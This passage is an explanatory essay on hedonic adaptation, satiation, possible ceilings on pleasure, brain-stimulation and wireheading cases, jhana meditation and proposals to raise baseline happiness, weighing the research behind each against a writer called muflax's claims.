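Researchers disagree about some of the events in the table, including unemployment. Replication Index reports that satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and mostly recovers when they find a job, without rising above its old level. The treadmill theory predicts instead that satisfaction recovers during unemployment and rises above its old level when people find work. But one of the newest large studies, a German one covered in *Happiness and life events* (Dolan, 2024), found relatively small and temporary falls in happiness after unemployment and mostly unclear effects of divorce, according to a copy of the report on the news site Nordot. The death of a partner or child reduced life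 satisfaction the most.

Some of this disagreement may come from treating unemployment as an event rather than a condition. If most people who lose a job soon find another, their average happiness will recover even if nobody gets used to being unemployed. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found that people in Germany adapted to having been laid off, but found little evidence that men adapted to being unemployed.

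Disability raises a similar problem, because many people in the panel studies who became disabled were older. Replication Index points out that their health may have kept getting worse, which would make adaptation hard to see. A study of people with mobility disabilities avoids some of this difficulty. Those born with a disability were more satisfied with their lives than those who acquired one later, and how long they had lived with it mattered less than whether they were born with it. If people just got used to their condition, the number of years should have mattered more. One explanation is that people born with a disability never had to give up an earlier idea of a good life.

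### Satisfied with life, or happy?

Most of these studies measured life satisfaction, which is a judgement about how your life is going, whereas muflax was interested in how experiences feel. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, tested whether life events affect the two differently. They combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people and eight events in family and working life, including marriage, bereavement and unemployment. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgements of their lives than on their feelings. The effects didn't depend on whether an event is usually considered good or bad.

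A later study, reported in Inquirer Technology's *Major life events have the biggest effect on well-being, says study*, found that marriage and retirement improved people's judgements of their lives but not their feelings. Being promoted or fired had little or no effect on well-being. The result for being fired shows again how much findings on job loss vary.

The best evidence about money comes from a study of Swedish lottery players, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020). The researchers analysed 3,362 survey responses from players 5 to 22 years after a draw, comparing big winners with similar players who, by chance, had won small prizes or nothing. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, so they couldn't pick whichever method gave the most striking result.

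Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large, at 0.016 and 0.013 standard deviations, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Mental health was measured by how often people had recently had various good and bad feelings. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seemed to come from people being more satisfied with their finances.

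The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people surveyed at least 11 years after their draw, it was 0.058 standard deviations for each $100,000, if anything larger than the overall figure. This is strong evidence against complete adaptation to being richer. It is weaker evidence on whether the joy of winning lasts, because the survey did not cover the first five years after the draw, and a burst of happiness could have faded by then. The winners also spent their money slowly, and many still had a good deal of it, which may partly explain why their satisfaction lasted.

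Lindqvist and colleagues also converted the 1978 lottery result to the scale they used for their own. It came to 0.014 standard deviations of happiness for each $100,000, almost the same as their own estimate of 0.016. The 1978 study was far too small to detect an effect of that size. Its winners had received an average of about $1.2 million each, in 2011 dollars, so by Lindqvist's estimate they should have been about 0.19 standard deviations happier than the comparison group. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, and Brickman and his colleagues had 22. Their result is therefore about what you would expect if money has a small, permanent effect on happiness and nobody adapts.

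People can stay more satisfied with one part of their lives, such as housing, after the gain in their satisfaction with life as a whole has faded. In an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, researchers gave prefabricated houses to randomly chosen families living in cardboard and tin shacks. According to Replication Index, the families' satisfaction with their housing rose substantially and stayed high. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose at first, but the gain had disappeared after about 28 months.

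Replication Index suggests that people don't think about their houses when asked about their lives in general, because they stop noticing a house that never changes. If so, the house may still be doing them good even though it no longer affects their answer. But asking about the house directly could overstate the pleasure it gives, since someone can sincerely say they are very satisfied with it at every interview without having felt any pleasure about it in between.

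Satisfaction might stop rising as life improves for at least two reasons. One is that people's standards rise, so a phone that delighted them in 2026 seems outdated in 2028. The other is that emotions respond mainly to change, so the excitement of a new home fades even for people whose standards stay the same. muflax's trouble with trashy books looks like a case of rising standards. A person who could keep their standards low would avoid that problem, which was the point of not learning to cook, but their excitement about improvements would still fade.

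### Getting tired of one thing

Satiation is easier to study than adaptation to life events, because researchers can repeat a snack or a song in one afternoon. In a 2018 review, *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, the psychologists Jeff Galak and Joseph Redden describe how enjoyment falls with repetition for many kinds of experience. They give three sorts of explanation. The body may respond differently as someone eats, for example because they are getting full. Perception may change, so that a repeated stimulus seems less vivid or distinctive. And people may reflect on how often they have had something and decide they ought to be tired of it.

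On the third explanation, satiation depends partly on how people think about what they are doing. In an earlier experiment by Redden, people tired of jelly beans more slowly when researchers drew attention to each bean's flavour, such as cherry or orange, than when they presented it as just another jelly bean. If a label can slow the decline in enjoyment, a fixed limit on how much pleasure a brain can produce from jelly beans can't fully explain that decline.

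Enjoyment also tends to recover after a break. Suppose your first chocolate gives you 8 units of pleasure and each one after it gives 80% as much as the one before. The second would give you 6.4 units and the third about 5.1, and you could never get more than 40 in one sitting, however many you ate. But if your enjoyment recovers overnight, five chocolates a day will give you about 27 units every day for as long as you like. In that case, the limit satiation puts on each sitting doesn't limit how much pleasure you can get in a lifetime.

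Variety also helps. With the same numbers, ten chocolates in one sitting would give you about 36 units, while five chocolates and five crisps would give you about 54 if tiring of one didn't make you tire of the other. So someone who cares only about the amount of pleasure has a good reason to seek variety. This weakens one kind of evidence for MixedNuts's view. People choose to mix laughter, food and music, but that doesn't show they value variety for its own sake, because mixing could just be the best way to get more pleasure from a brain that satiates.

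People may also overestimate how quickly they will get bored. In *Enjoy It Again* (2019), Ed O'Brien reports seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first three, everyone did something once, such as visiting a museum exhibit, watching a film or playing a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low, even when enjoyment did decline the second time.

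The main reason seemed to be that people had missed more than they realised the first time. The error depended on how complex the experience was, and people who repeated it noticed new things. This fits the view that much of fun is learning, since watching a film a second time can still teach you something. The last two studies also suggest that people sometimes move on from pleasures too early. Participants gave something up to avoid a repeat, though they would have enjoyed it as much as the new alternative, or more.

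A second viewing is far less repetition than muflax's 4,000 plays of a single song, which at four minutes each would take 11 days without a break. But other people also replay songs heavily. For *Extreme Re-Listening* (2019), Frederick Conrad and colleagues surveyed about 200 people on the song they were currently playing most often. Many played it every day, and on average respondents estimated that they had heard it hundreds of times. People who described their song as bittersweet reported many more plays than people whose song made them happy. That partly supports MixedNuts's claim that some feelings are more enjoyable for being bittersweet, though a count of plays doesn't measure enjoyment.

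This study can't show how common it is to keep loving a song, because the researchers asked only about songs people were still playing, so any that people had loved for a week and then couldn't stand were left out. People also had to estimate how often they had listened, which is hard to do accurately after the first few dozen times. The study does show that some people choose to repeat an experience hundreds of times, which would be hard to explain if satiation were as severe as muflax said.

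### Why people might adapt

Diener and colleagues give a standard explanation for why good feelings fade, which seems wasteful if those feelings help an animal to choose well. Once the animal stops noticing something constant, it can attend to what is new, which is more likely to need a quick response. For example, a person who has stopped noticing the feel of their shirt will still notice a spider on the collar.

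The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker gave a more exact explanation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that animals evolved for comparing their options. The instrument has two faults. Happiness can't go above a maximum or below a minimum, and an animal can't tell two options apart if the difference in how they feel is too small.

Suppose an animal's happiness runs from 0 to 10, and it can't notice differences smaller than 1. It might find anything from 0 to 1,000 berries in a day. If it gets one point of happiness for every 100 berries, a valley with 530 berries feels like 5.3 and one with 570 feels like 5.7. The animal can't tell which is better, so it may choose the valley with 530 and go hungry needlessly.

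The scale would be more useful if it covered only the amounts the animal is likely to meet. Suppose every valley nearby has 500 to 600 berries, and the scale now runs from 0 at 500 to 10 at 600. The two valleys feel like 3 and 7, and the choice is easy. But if the animal moves to a region where the valleys have 800 to 900 berries, they will all feel like 10. To be useful again, the scale has to move up, so that 800 feels like 0 and 850 like 5. The animal now has about 300 more berries a day and is no happier on average than before.

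In Rayo and Becker's model, the best scale is as steep as possible around what the animal can expect to achieve. In the extreme case, happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a single threshold, and the threshold moves as expectations change. The animal's own past and its neighbours' success are both useful for setting the threshold, since they indicate what is achievable. This would explain why people get used to higher salaries and compare themselves with their colleagues.

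The model shows that adaptation could be useful, but it doesn't show that human adaptation evolved for this reason. It also seems to predict more adaptation than people show. If feelings adjust to what someone can achieve, you might expect people with permanent disabilities to recover much more than they do in the panel studies. A defender could reply that those studies measured life satisfaction, which isn't the feeling the model describes, or that too few of our ancestors lived long after serious injuries for evolution to have had much effect on how people adapt to them.

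Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan approached the question with simulations in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022). Their simulated agents learned by trial and error to find rewards such as food in small grid worlds. An ordinary agent of this kind learns only from the rewards it finds. The researchers gave some agents a different reward function, which can be written as:

felt reward = w₁ × (objective reward) + w₂ × (objective reward − expectation) + w₃ × (objective reward − aspiration)

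The objective reward is what the world provides, such as the food. The second term makes the agent respond to surprise, much like the prediction errors in Rutledge and colleagues' happiness equation. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level, a standard the agent tries to reach. The three weights determine how much each term matters.

Suppose all three weights are 1, the food is worth 1 and the aspiration level is 0.5. An agent that finds the food without expecting any feels 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Once the agent has got used to the food and expects it, the middle term drops to zero and the agent feels 1.5 from the same food.

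The agents that compared rewards with expectations and aspirations learned faster and collected more objective reward than ordinary agents in a wide range of worlds, but they were less happy, judging by their felt rewards. Comparison helped mainly by making them explore. Suppose an agent at first expects nothing from any square, and its aspiration level is 0.1. An empty square gives an objective reward of 0, which is 0.1 below the aspiration, so the agent comes to rate every empty square it has visited slightly below the ones it hasn't tried. It keeps moving to new squares until it finds something good. Expectations were most useful when rewards were rare or the world kept changing.

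Too much dissatisfaction also made agents do worse. When their comparisons were left unchecked, or when they had too many similar options, they kept looking for something better even though what they had was good enough. Dubey and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people get stuck always wanting more. An agent that explored for some other reason, such as curiosity, might need less dissatisfaction to do equally well, so the simulations don't show that clever creatures have to be discontented.

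### Better things or a different brain

Adaptation makes it hard to become much happier by getting better and better things. The Swedish winners needed a great deal of money for a small gain in satisfaction, and the effect on how happy they felt was even smaller. muflax could take this as an argument for acting on the brain directly, since ordinary improvements to life seem to be an inefficient way of producing pleasure. But some changes have lasting effects on happiness, and many of the clearest examples are harmful ones, such as unemployment and disability. Preventing those could do more for people's happiness than giving them better films to watch.

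muflax also used fading enjoyment in an argument that pleasure has ceilings, and here adaptation is no help, because a brain can have either one without the other. Suppose what you feel each day is simply the difference between today's experience and yesterday's. If your experiences are always worth 10, you feel nothing. If they jump to 20 and stay there, you feel 10 for a day and then nothing again. If they jump from 20 to 1,020, you feel 1,000. This brain adapts completely, but it has no ceiling. Another brain might feel every experience at its full value up to a maximum of 10, and never get used to anything. It has a ceiling, and it could stay there for years. muflax's Best Movie could have held its record because muflax's brain had reached a limit, or because muflax now compared every new film with *Moulin Rouge*.

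Adaptation also doesn't show how many components enjoyment has. Pleasure could fade with repetition whether there is one kind or five hundred. The closest this research comes to a count is Diener and colleagues' finding that pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions and life satisfaction can change separately. Of these, only pleasant emotions are a kind of enjoyment, and they might have one part or many.

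The most important gap for muflax's plan is that these studies involved changes to people's circumstances or experiences, but not to the mechanism of adaptation. If people adapt because the brain compares each experience with what it expected, a bigger experience would only raise the expectation. Producing the feeling after that comparison might avoid the problem, or the brain might adjust at that stage too, as it does when people develop tolerance to drugs. We can't learn which would happen by observing lottery winners.

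Even if someone could be kept permanently at maximum happiness, Rayo and Becker's model suggests they would lose a way of choosing between options. Before its scale moves, the animal in the rich region is as happy as it can be everywhere it goes, so it cannot tell a valley with 800 berries from one with 900. A person at a permanent maximum would have the same problem with every choice, unless they had some other way of deciding what was worth doing.

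## Is there a ceiling on pleasure, and can it be reached directly?

Nobody can stay at maximum pleasure unless pleasure has a maximum. muflax thought it did, but the claim that pleasure is bounded can mean at least three things. It can mean that there is a limit to how much pleasure a person can feel at any moment, which is what muflax meant. It can also mean that pleasure has diminishing returns, so each extra amount of the same thing adds less pleasure than the one before. Or it can mean that there is a limit to a person's total pleasure over a lifetime.

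Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose doses of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give you 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of pleasure, and each further doubling adds another unit. Returns diminish, but there is no ceiling. Now suppose pleasure has a ceiling of 10 units a minute. In 80 years, or about 42 million minutes, you could get at most about 420 million units, but if you lived forever there would be no lifetime limit. There could also be a lifetime limit without a ceiling. Imagine a minute at 10 units a minute, then a quarter of a minute at 20, then a sixteenth of a minute at 40, and so on. The intensity would rise without limit while the total stayed below 20 units.

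muflax's Best Song is only weak evidence for a ceiling. Suppose you hear 1,000 songs and then another 1,000, and your enjoyment of each is random, with no upper limit. Your favourite is equally likely to be any of the 2,000, so there is a 50% chance that you heard it among the first 1,000. If you heard 3,000 songs before and 1,000 after, the chance is 75%. So a favourite will often go unbeaten for years even if there is no ceiling. Playing it about 4,000 times is some evidence against steep diminishing returns, at least for that song and that listener. It isn't evidence of a lifetime limit, since muflax could have gone on playing it.

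### Limits in the brain

The best reason to expect a ceiling is that brains are finite. After a neuron fires, it needs about a thousandth of a second before it can fire again, so it can't fire more than about 1,000 times a second. Drugs run into a similar limit, because they work by attaching to receptors, and a brain has only so many of those. In the simplest model, the share of receptors that a drug occupies is:

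share occupied = C / (C + K)

Here C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration that occupies half the receptors. If K is 10, a concentration of 10 occupies 50% of them, 90 occupies 90%, and 990 occupies 99%. Going from 90 to 990 takes eleven times as much of the drug and gains only nine percentage points. In this model, occupancy has diminishing returns and a ceiling of 100%, which it never quite reaches.

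A more general argument doesn't depend on these details. If a brain has a finite number of distinguishable states, and how much pleasure it feels depends only on its state, then some state must be the most pleasant, or several tie. muflax's second premise is therefore probably true of any particular human brain. But we can't tell from this argument how high the ceiling is or whether anyone has come near it, and a bigger brain might have a higher one.

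### Scales that stop at ten

We can't find the ceiling with questionnaires either, because their scales have a top score. Someone who rates the best day of their life a 10 and then has a better one can only give it another 10, so their ratings would level off even if their feelings kept getting stronger.

In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019), Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, argues that the most intense pleasures and pains are orders of magnitude stronger than mild ones. He starts from Weber's law. Under Weber's law, people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is a large enough proportion of the original, so if you can't tell 100 grams from 105, you can't tell 200 from 210. The usual explanation is that the senses compress strong stimuli before we experience them. Gómez-Emilsson suspects that the intensity of pleasure and pain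 isn't compressed this way, and that people are bad at noticing small differences between very intense feelings.

Much of Gómez-Emilsson's evidence is about pain. Justin Schmidt tried the stings of over 80 insect species and rated them from 1 to 4. He said that ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten of those equal one bullet ant sting. By that rule, a 4 is 1,000 times as painful as a 1. The instructions for a scale used by people with cluster headaches define a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. These are impressions from people who know the pains well, not measurements, and pleasure needn't have the same range as pain. For pleasure, Gómez-Emilsson cites accounts of meditation and of ecstatic epileptic seizures. A character in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, probably drawing on the author's own epilepsy, says that one would gladly give up ten years of life for a few seconds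 of such bliss.

He also paid online workers $1.75 each to describe their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, and discarded 13 of the 110 responses as likely to be from bots. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) analyses the other 97. The median respondent said their best experience was twice as pleasurable as their second best. Of the 64 people whose answers about pleasure could be compared, 88% described a bigger gap than their own scores implied. For example, someone might score two experiences at 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25, but say the first was twice as good as the second.

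Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that just a few gaps of this size would make the best pleasures 100 times as intense as the mildest. Seven doublings would be enough. But this assumes that the gaps further down are equally large. Your pleasures could have intensities of 10, 5, 4.8, 4.6 and so on, down to 1. Then the best would be twice as intense as the second best, but only ten times as intense as the mildest.

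They also ran simulations and found that people's answers fitted a bell curve less well than a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme experiences are much more common. But they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so this tested the shape of the spread and not its size. A few people who exaggerate could produce the same shape.

It isn't clear that everyone was rating pleasure. Respondents weren't told whether to consider the best minute of their lives or the best month. The most common answers were falling in love, with 42 mentions, and the birth of children, with 41, while 13 people mentioned graduating from college. A parent who says a daughter's birth was five times better than graduation might mean it mattered more. The two papers also describe the sample differently. In 2019, Gómez-Emilsson explained that he had requested 90 of the 110 responses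 from "Masters", workers with a good record of completing tasks on the site. The 2023 paper says respondents needed a master's qualification and calls them highly educated.

Gómez-Emilsson acknowledged from the start that the survey lacked scientific rigour. In *Review of Log Scales* (2022), he still thinks the general picture is roughly correct, but says the exact quantities are uncertain. They depend heavily on how you count. In a thought experiment in the 2023 paper, an experimenter adds pleasure in tiny amounts and scores one point whenever the person notices a difference. In the 2022 review, each noticeable step instead multiplies the feeling by a constant. After 200 steps, the first method gives a score of 200. If the constant is 1.05, the second makes the feeling about 17,000 times as strong as at the start. We don't know which method is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

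The distribution of pleasure can have a heavy tail and still have a ceiling. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that the maximum firing rate of neurons may limit experience, but say the limit could be very high. A high ceiling would make muflax's plan more attractive, because if it is 100 times higher than anything *Moulin Rouge* made muflax feel, ordinary life leaves out nearly all the pleasure a brain can feel.

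### Pleasure as relief from a need

There may be a lifetime limit even if there is no useful ceiling. On an old view, pleasure comes from meeting a need, so you can't have more of it than you have needs to meet. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical version. The body tries to keep quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar near their ideal levels. They call the distance from those levels "drive", and define reward as a fall in drive:

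reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose your thirst is at 10, and a drink brings it down to 0. Your reward is 10 − 0 = +10. As your thirst rises back to 10 over the day, your reward is 0 − 10 = −10, so the whole cycle adds up to zero.

The same thing happens however many times you repeat the cycle, because every rise in drive cancels an earlier fall. Over any period, your total reward is your drive at the beginning minus your drive at the end. Someone who starts life with a drive of 10 can never get a lifetime total above 10, even after thousands of drinks. Making yourself thirsty on purpose to enjoy the next drink wouldn't help.

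The order does matter if an animal cares less about the future. Suppose it values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. Drinking now and being thirsty tomorrow is worth 10 − 9 = +1, while being thirsty now and drinking tomorrow is worth −10 + 9 = −1. Keramati and Gutkin show that an animal which discounts the future maximises reward by staying close to its ideal state. One that doesn't has no reason to prefer a short route back to health over a dangerous detour. But discounting only affects how good the plan looks beforehand. The rises and falls in drive over the two days still add up to zero.

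The model can also produce diminishing returns. Suppose drive is the square of the number of glasses of water you need. If you need three glasses, your drive is 9, and the first glass lowers it to 4, which gives a reward of 5. The second gives 3 and the third gives 1. A fourth would take you past the ideal level and give −1.

Keramati and Gutkin define the reward that an animal learns from, which may not be the pleasure it feels. Thirst often returns so slowly that you don't notice it for hours, while a cold drink is intensely pleasant at once, so the pleasure in a cycle might well outweigh the discomfort. Many enjoyments also don't seem to meet any bodily need. Even for the reward an animal learns from, a cycle totals zero only if relief is the only reward. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that doesn't depend on drive. If each drink carries a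 bonus of 1, every cycle nets +1 and the lifetime limit disappears.

Keramati and Gutkin's discussion of taste is more encouraging for anyone seeking a direct route to pleasure. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how far a drink will reduce a need, and treats that estimate as the reward. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy. In their equations, a hungry animal could get a reward of +2 from every sip of saccharin while its hunger stayed at 10. Since its hunger hasn't gone down, no later loss of 2 cancels the reward. An electrode that produced the same false estimate might also avoid the zero total, at least until the brain learned to correct the mistake.

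### What electrodes produce

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in the early 1950s that rats will work for electrical stimulation of the brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was giving a rat quarter-second pulses of current when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse. He and Milner later tested rats in boxes where the animals could stimulate themselves, and reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's textbook illustration *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

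Pressing a lever shows only that a rat wants the stimulation, though many people took it as evidence that Olds had found the brain's pleasure centres. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein applied current to a brain region where it made rats eat eagerly, and watched the rats' faces when they tasted sugar. The rats didn't lick their lips any more than usual, which suggests that the current made them want food without making them like it more.

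The evidence from people is similar. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), a review of this research, reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that causes surges of dopamine, doesn't increase people's ratings of pleasure. Dopamine surges in the nucleus accumbens correlate much more closely with how much people want more of a drug than with how much they like it.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues at Tulane University began putting electrodes in people's brains in the 1950s. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment they published in 1963. They placed electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button that each activated one electrode. They then changed which electrodes the controls activated and how strong the current was. The article treats the experiment as a clear case of mind control.

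Some of Heath's patients did report pleasure. One man said that stimulating his septal area felt like building up to an orgasm, but he couldn't reach it, and he sometimes pressed the button frantically. Another patient pressed most often for a site that irritated him, because it made him feel that he was about to remember something. His case is unusually clear evidence that someone can keep pressing a button without liking the result. Heath's best-known patient pressed up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath described him as overwhelmed by euphoria, but Berridge has pointed out that the reports never quote him saying the stimulation felt good. Heath's cases show wanting and some liking, but not the perfect bliss people often associate with them.

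The case that best fits the usual fear of wireheading was accidental. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, describe a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. According to the report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to make the current stronger. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back. In the last two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and was at times almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can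 become addicted to brain stimulation.

She probably did like the erotic sensations, at least at first. But she begged others to take the device away and then demanded it back, so she seems to have wanted it much more than she liked what it did to her life. If a wire that produces pleasure also produces this kind of wanting, measuring its benefit by hours of use would greatly overstate it.

The best evidence that stimulation can produce liking comes from *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues. They describe a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. Synofzik asked the man to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10 at different voltages. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts he rated his happiness at 10, had no anxiety, and compared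 the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he said it was fantastic but a bit too much, and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked to be made a little happier for the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused.

This man described how he felt instead of only pressing a button, so the case is evidence of liking, though some of his happiness may have been relief from anxiety. His ratings also illustrate the problem with scales, because he had already given a 10 at 4 volts and couldn't have gone higher at 5 even if he had felt happier. In their thought experiment, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy place a person's ceiling at the point where extra pleasure turns into discomfort that the experimenter can't correct. By that test, this man may have reached his ceiling somewhere between 4 and 5 volts. But the limit might be specific to that electrode, since the current also affected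 nearby neurons and may have caused his anxiety directly.

Doctors can't reliably produce euphoria by stimulating a brain. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2023) reports that two thirds of electrode contacts have no notable effect on mood or smiling, and that side effects limit how much current doctors can use. In a study covered by *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2020), stimulating the nucleus accumbens didn't significantly improve patients' scores on individual questions related to loss of pleasure, such as one about being unable to feel.

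Synofzik and his colleagues saw no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier than normal, but thought the risks, cost and lack of evidence counted against it for now. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* asks whether the doctors or the patient should decide how happy the patient should be. The case of the woman with the thalamic electrode shows why this is difficult, because she asked for opposite things at different times.

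### Tolerance

A method that works the first time might stop working. In Solomon and Corbit's theory, a pleasure sets off an opposing process in the brain, and you feel the difference between the two. With repetition, the opposing process gets stronger and lasts longer, while the direct effect of the drug or activity stays about the same.

Suppose a drug's direct effect adds 10 units of pleasure, and the opposing process subtracts 2 at first. You feel 8 while the drug lasts and −2 for a while after it wears off. After months of use, the opposing process subtracts 9, so you feel only 1 from the drug and −9 afterwards. If you double the dose, you feel 11 until the opposing process grows again. The drug has made your life worse without changing the maximum pleasure your brain can produce.

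Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which researchers observed the opposing process on its own. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. The researchers gave animals a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves up in advance. The experiment measured temperature, not pleasure, but it shows that some tolerance is learned and depends on the situation, so tolerance isn't just caused by receptors wearing out.

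*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay defending a careful form of wireheading, claims that electrodes in the nucleus accumbens avoid both tolerance and the bad feelings of withdrawal, but it gives no source. Olds's rats kept working for stimulation for a long time, but that is evidence of lasting wanting rather than lasting pleasure. The woman who kept trying to turn up her current may have become tolerant to it, or she may have wanted more than she had ever had. To find out whether electrically produced pleasure lasts, researchers would have to keep the setting the same for months or years and repeatedly ask people how they felt and, separately, how much they wanted the current.

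### Bliss without a wire

Some meditators say they can produce intense pleasure just by concentrating until they enter states of deep absorption, which Buddhist traditions call jhanas. Teachers usually list eight or nine. Gómez-Emilsson quotes an account of the first, in which pleasant sensations in the body grow until they explode into ecstasy strong enough to make pain in the legs disappear.

In 2013, Michael Hagerty and colleagues published the first brain recordings of someone entering these states, using one very experienced meditator. When he reported joy, activity increased in several areas, including the nucleus accumbens. The researchers considered and rejected three external ways he might have been stimulating his reward system, and concluded that he was doing it by thought alone.

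Newer research uses better scanners but still has very few participants. In a study published in 2024, Winson Yang and colleagues collected about four hours of data from one expert meditator over 27 sessions. They found distinctive patterns of activity across the brain during jhana, some of which varied with the meditator's descriptions of the experience. Repeated scans make it less likely that the patterns were due to chance, but data from one person can't show how common the ability is. Activity in the nucleus accumbens also doesn't by itself distinguish wanting from liking, so the best evidence of pleasure in both studies is what the meditators said.

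If these reports are accurate, some people already have something close to muflax's button, but they don't seem to press it all day. Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher who has written about his own practice, called the pleasure far better than sex but said he didn't feel compelled to keep returning to it. This is almost the opposite of the woman with the electrode. His experience suggests that intense liking needn't create intense wanting, and that a person who can have bliss at any time may feel less need for it.

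Experienced meditators also tend to move on from the most exciting jhanas. In the traditional sequence, the ecstasy of the first two fades into quiet contentment in the third, and the fourth is calmer still. Practitioners often describe the calmer states as better. Perhaps the most intense pleasure isn't the most pleasant state overall, or perhaps meditators tire of intensity. But people who spend years learning to meditate aren't typical, and many of them follow a tradition that warns against craving pleasure, so someone like muflax might use the same skill very differently.

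### Raising the baseline

The philosopher David Pearce thinks we should raise the whole range of our feelings instead of trying to stay at the top of the current one. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering and make everyone's ordinary mood blissful. People would still feel better at some moments than others, so their feelings would continue to guide them, but their worst moments would be better than our best. He suggests that if today's feelings run from −10 to 10, our descendants' might run from 70 to 100.

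Rayo and Becker's permanently happy animal had trouble choosing between valleys. Pearce's proposal avoids this problem because a valley with 800 berries might feel like 70 and one with 900 like 100.

But there must be enough room under the ceiling for feelings to guide your choices. Suppose your feelings run from −10 to 10 and you can't notice differences smaller than 1. That gives you 20 noticeable steps. If genetic engineers raise the bottom to 7 and can't move the ceiling, only three steps are left. To keep all 20, they would have to raise the ceiling to 27 or make you sensitive to differences of 0.15. Pearce's proposal therefore depends on building a different kind of brain, or on Gómez-Emilsson being right that we can already feel far more than we usually do.

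Supporters of the idea often mention Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who has felt almost no pain in her life. Doctors became interested in her in her sixties, when she reported no pain after a hand operation that usually hurts a great deal. In 2019, researchers reported that she had two unusual genetic features affecting FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Her levels of anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis, were unusually high. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and described herself as happy.

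Her life shows that a person can function well into old age with very little pain or anxiety. The drawbacks are that she is forgetful and has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her skin. It may be hard to give other people the same advantages. In a 2012 trial, a drug blocked the FAAH enzyme as intended but did not relieve pain in people with arthritis of the knee.

Cameron is also a better example of unusually mild lows than of unusually intense highs. A score of zero on a depression questionnaire means that someone has none of the listed symptoms, so a quietly content person and an ecstatic one would both score zero. Nobody has shown that her best moments are better than other people's.

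## Is "maximise pleasure" a coherent goal?

Even if muflax was right that enjoyment has a few components, each with a ceiling, "maximise pleasure" might not describe anything a person could aim at. Nobody can follow the instruction "find the largest whole number", because no such number exists. But "run a hundred metres as fast as you can" has a clear meaning, because there are facts about which of two runs is faster, even if you don't know how fast you can run or how to train for it.

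For "maximise pleasure" to be as clear as the race, four things have to be true:

- One scale covers all pleasures.
- Some rule combines different components, and different moments, into an overall amount.
- At least one possible state has as much pleasure as any other.
- The pleasure belongs to a fixed subject, such as one person.

Whether pleasure is the only thing worth having is a separate question, since a goal can be clear and still be bad.

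### One scale

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* mentions the objection that "maximum pleasure" assumes a common measure that nobody can have. An example in the utilitarian Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* makes this look too pessimistic. A tragedy and a farce fill your mind with very different thoughts and images, but you can often say confidently which you would enjoy more.

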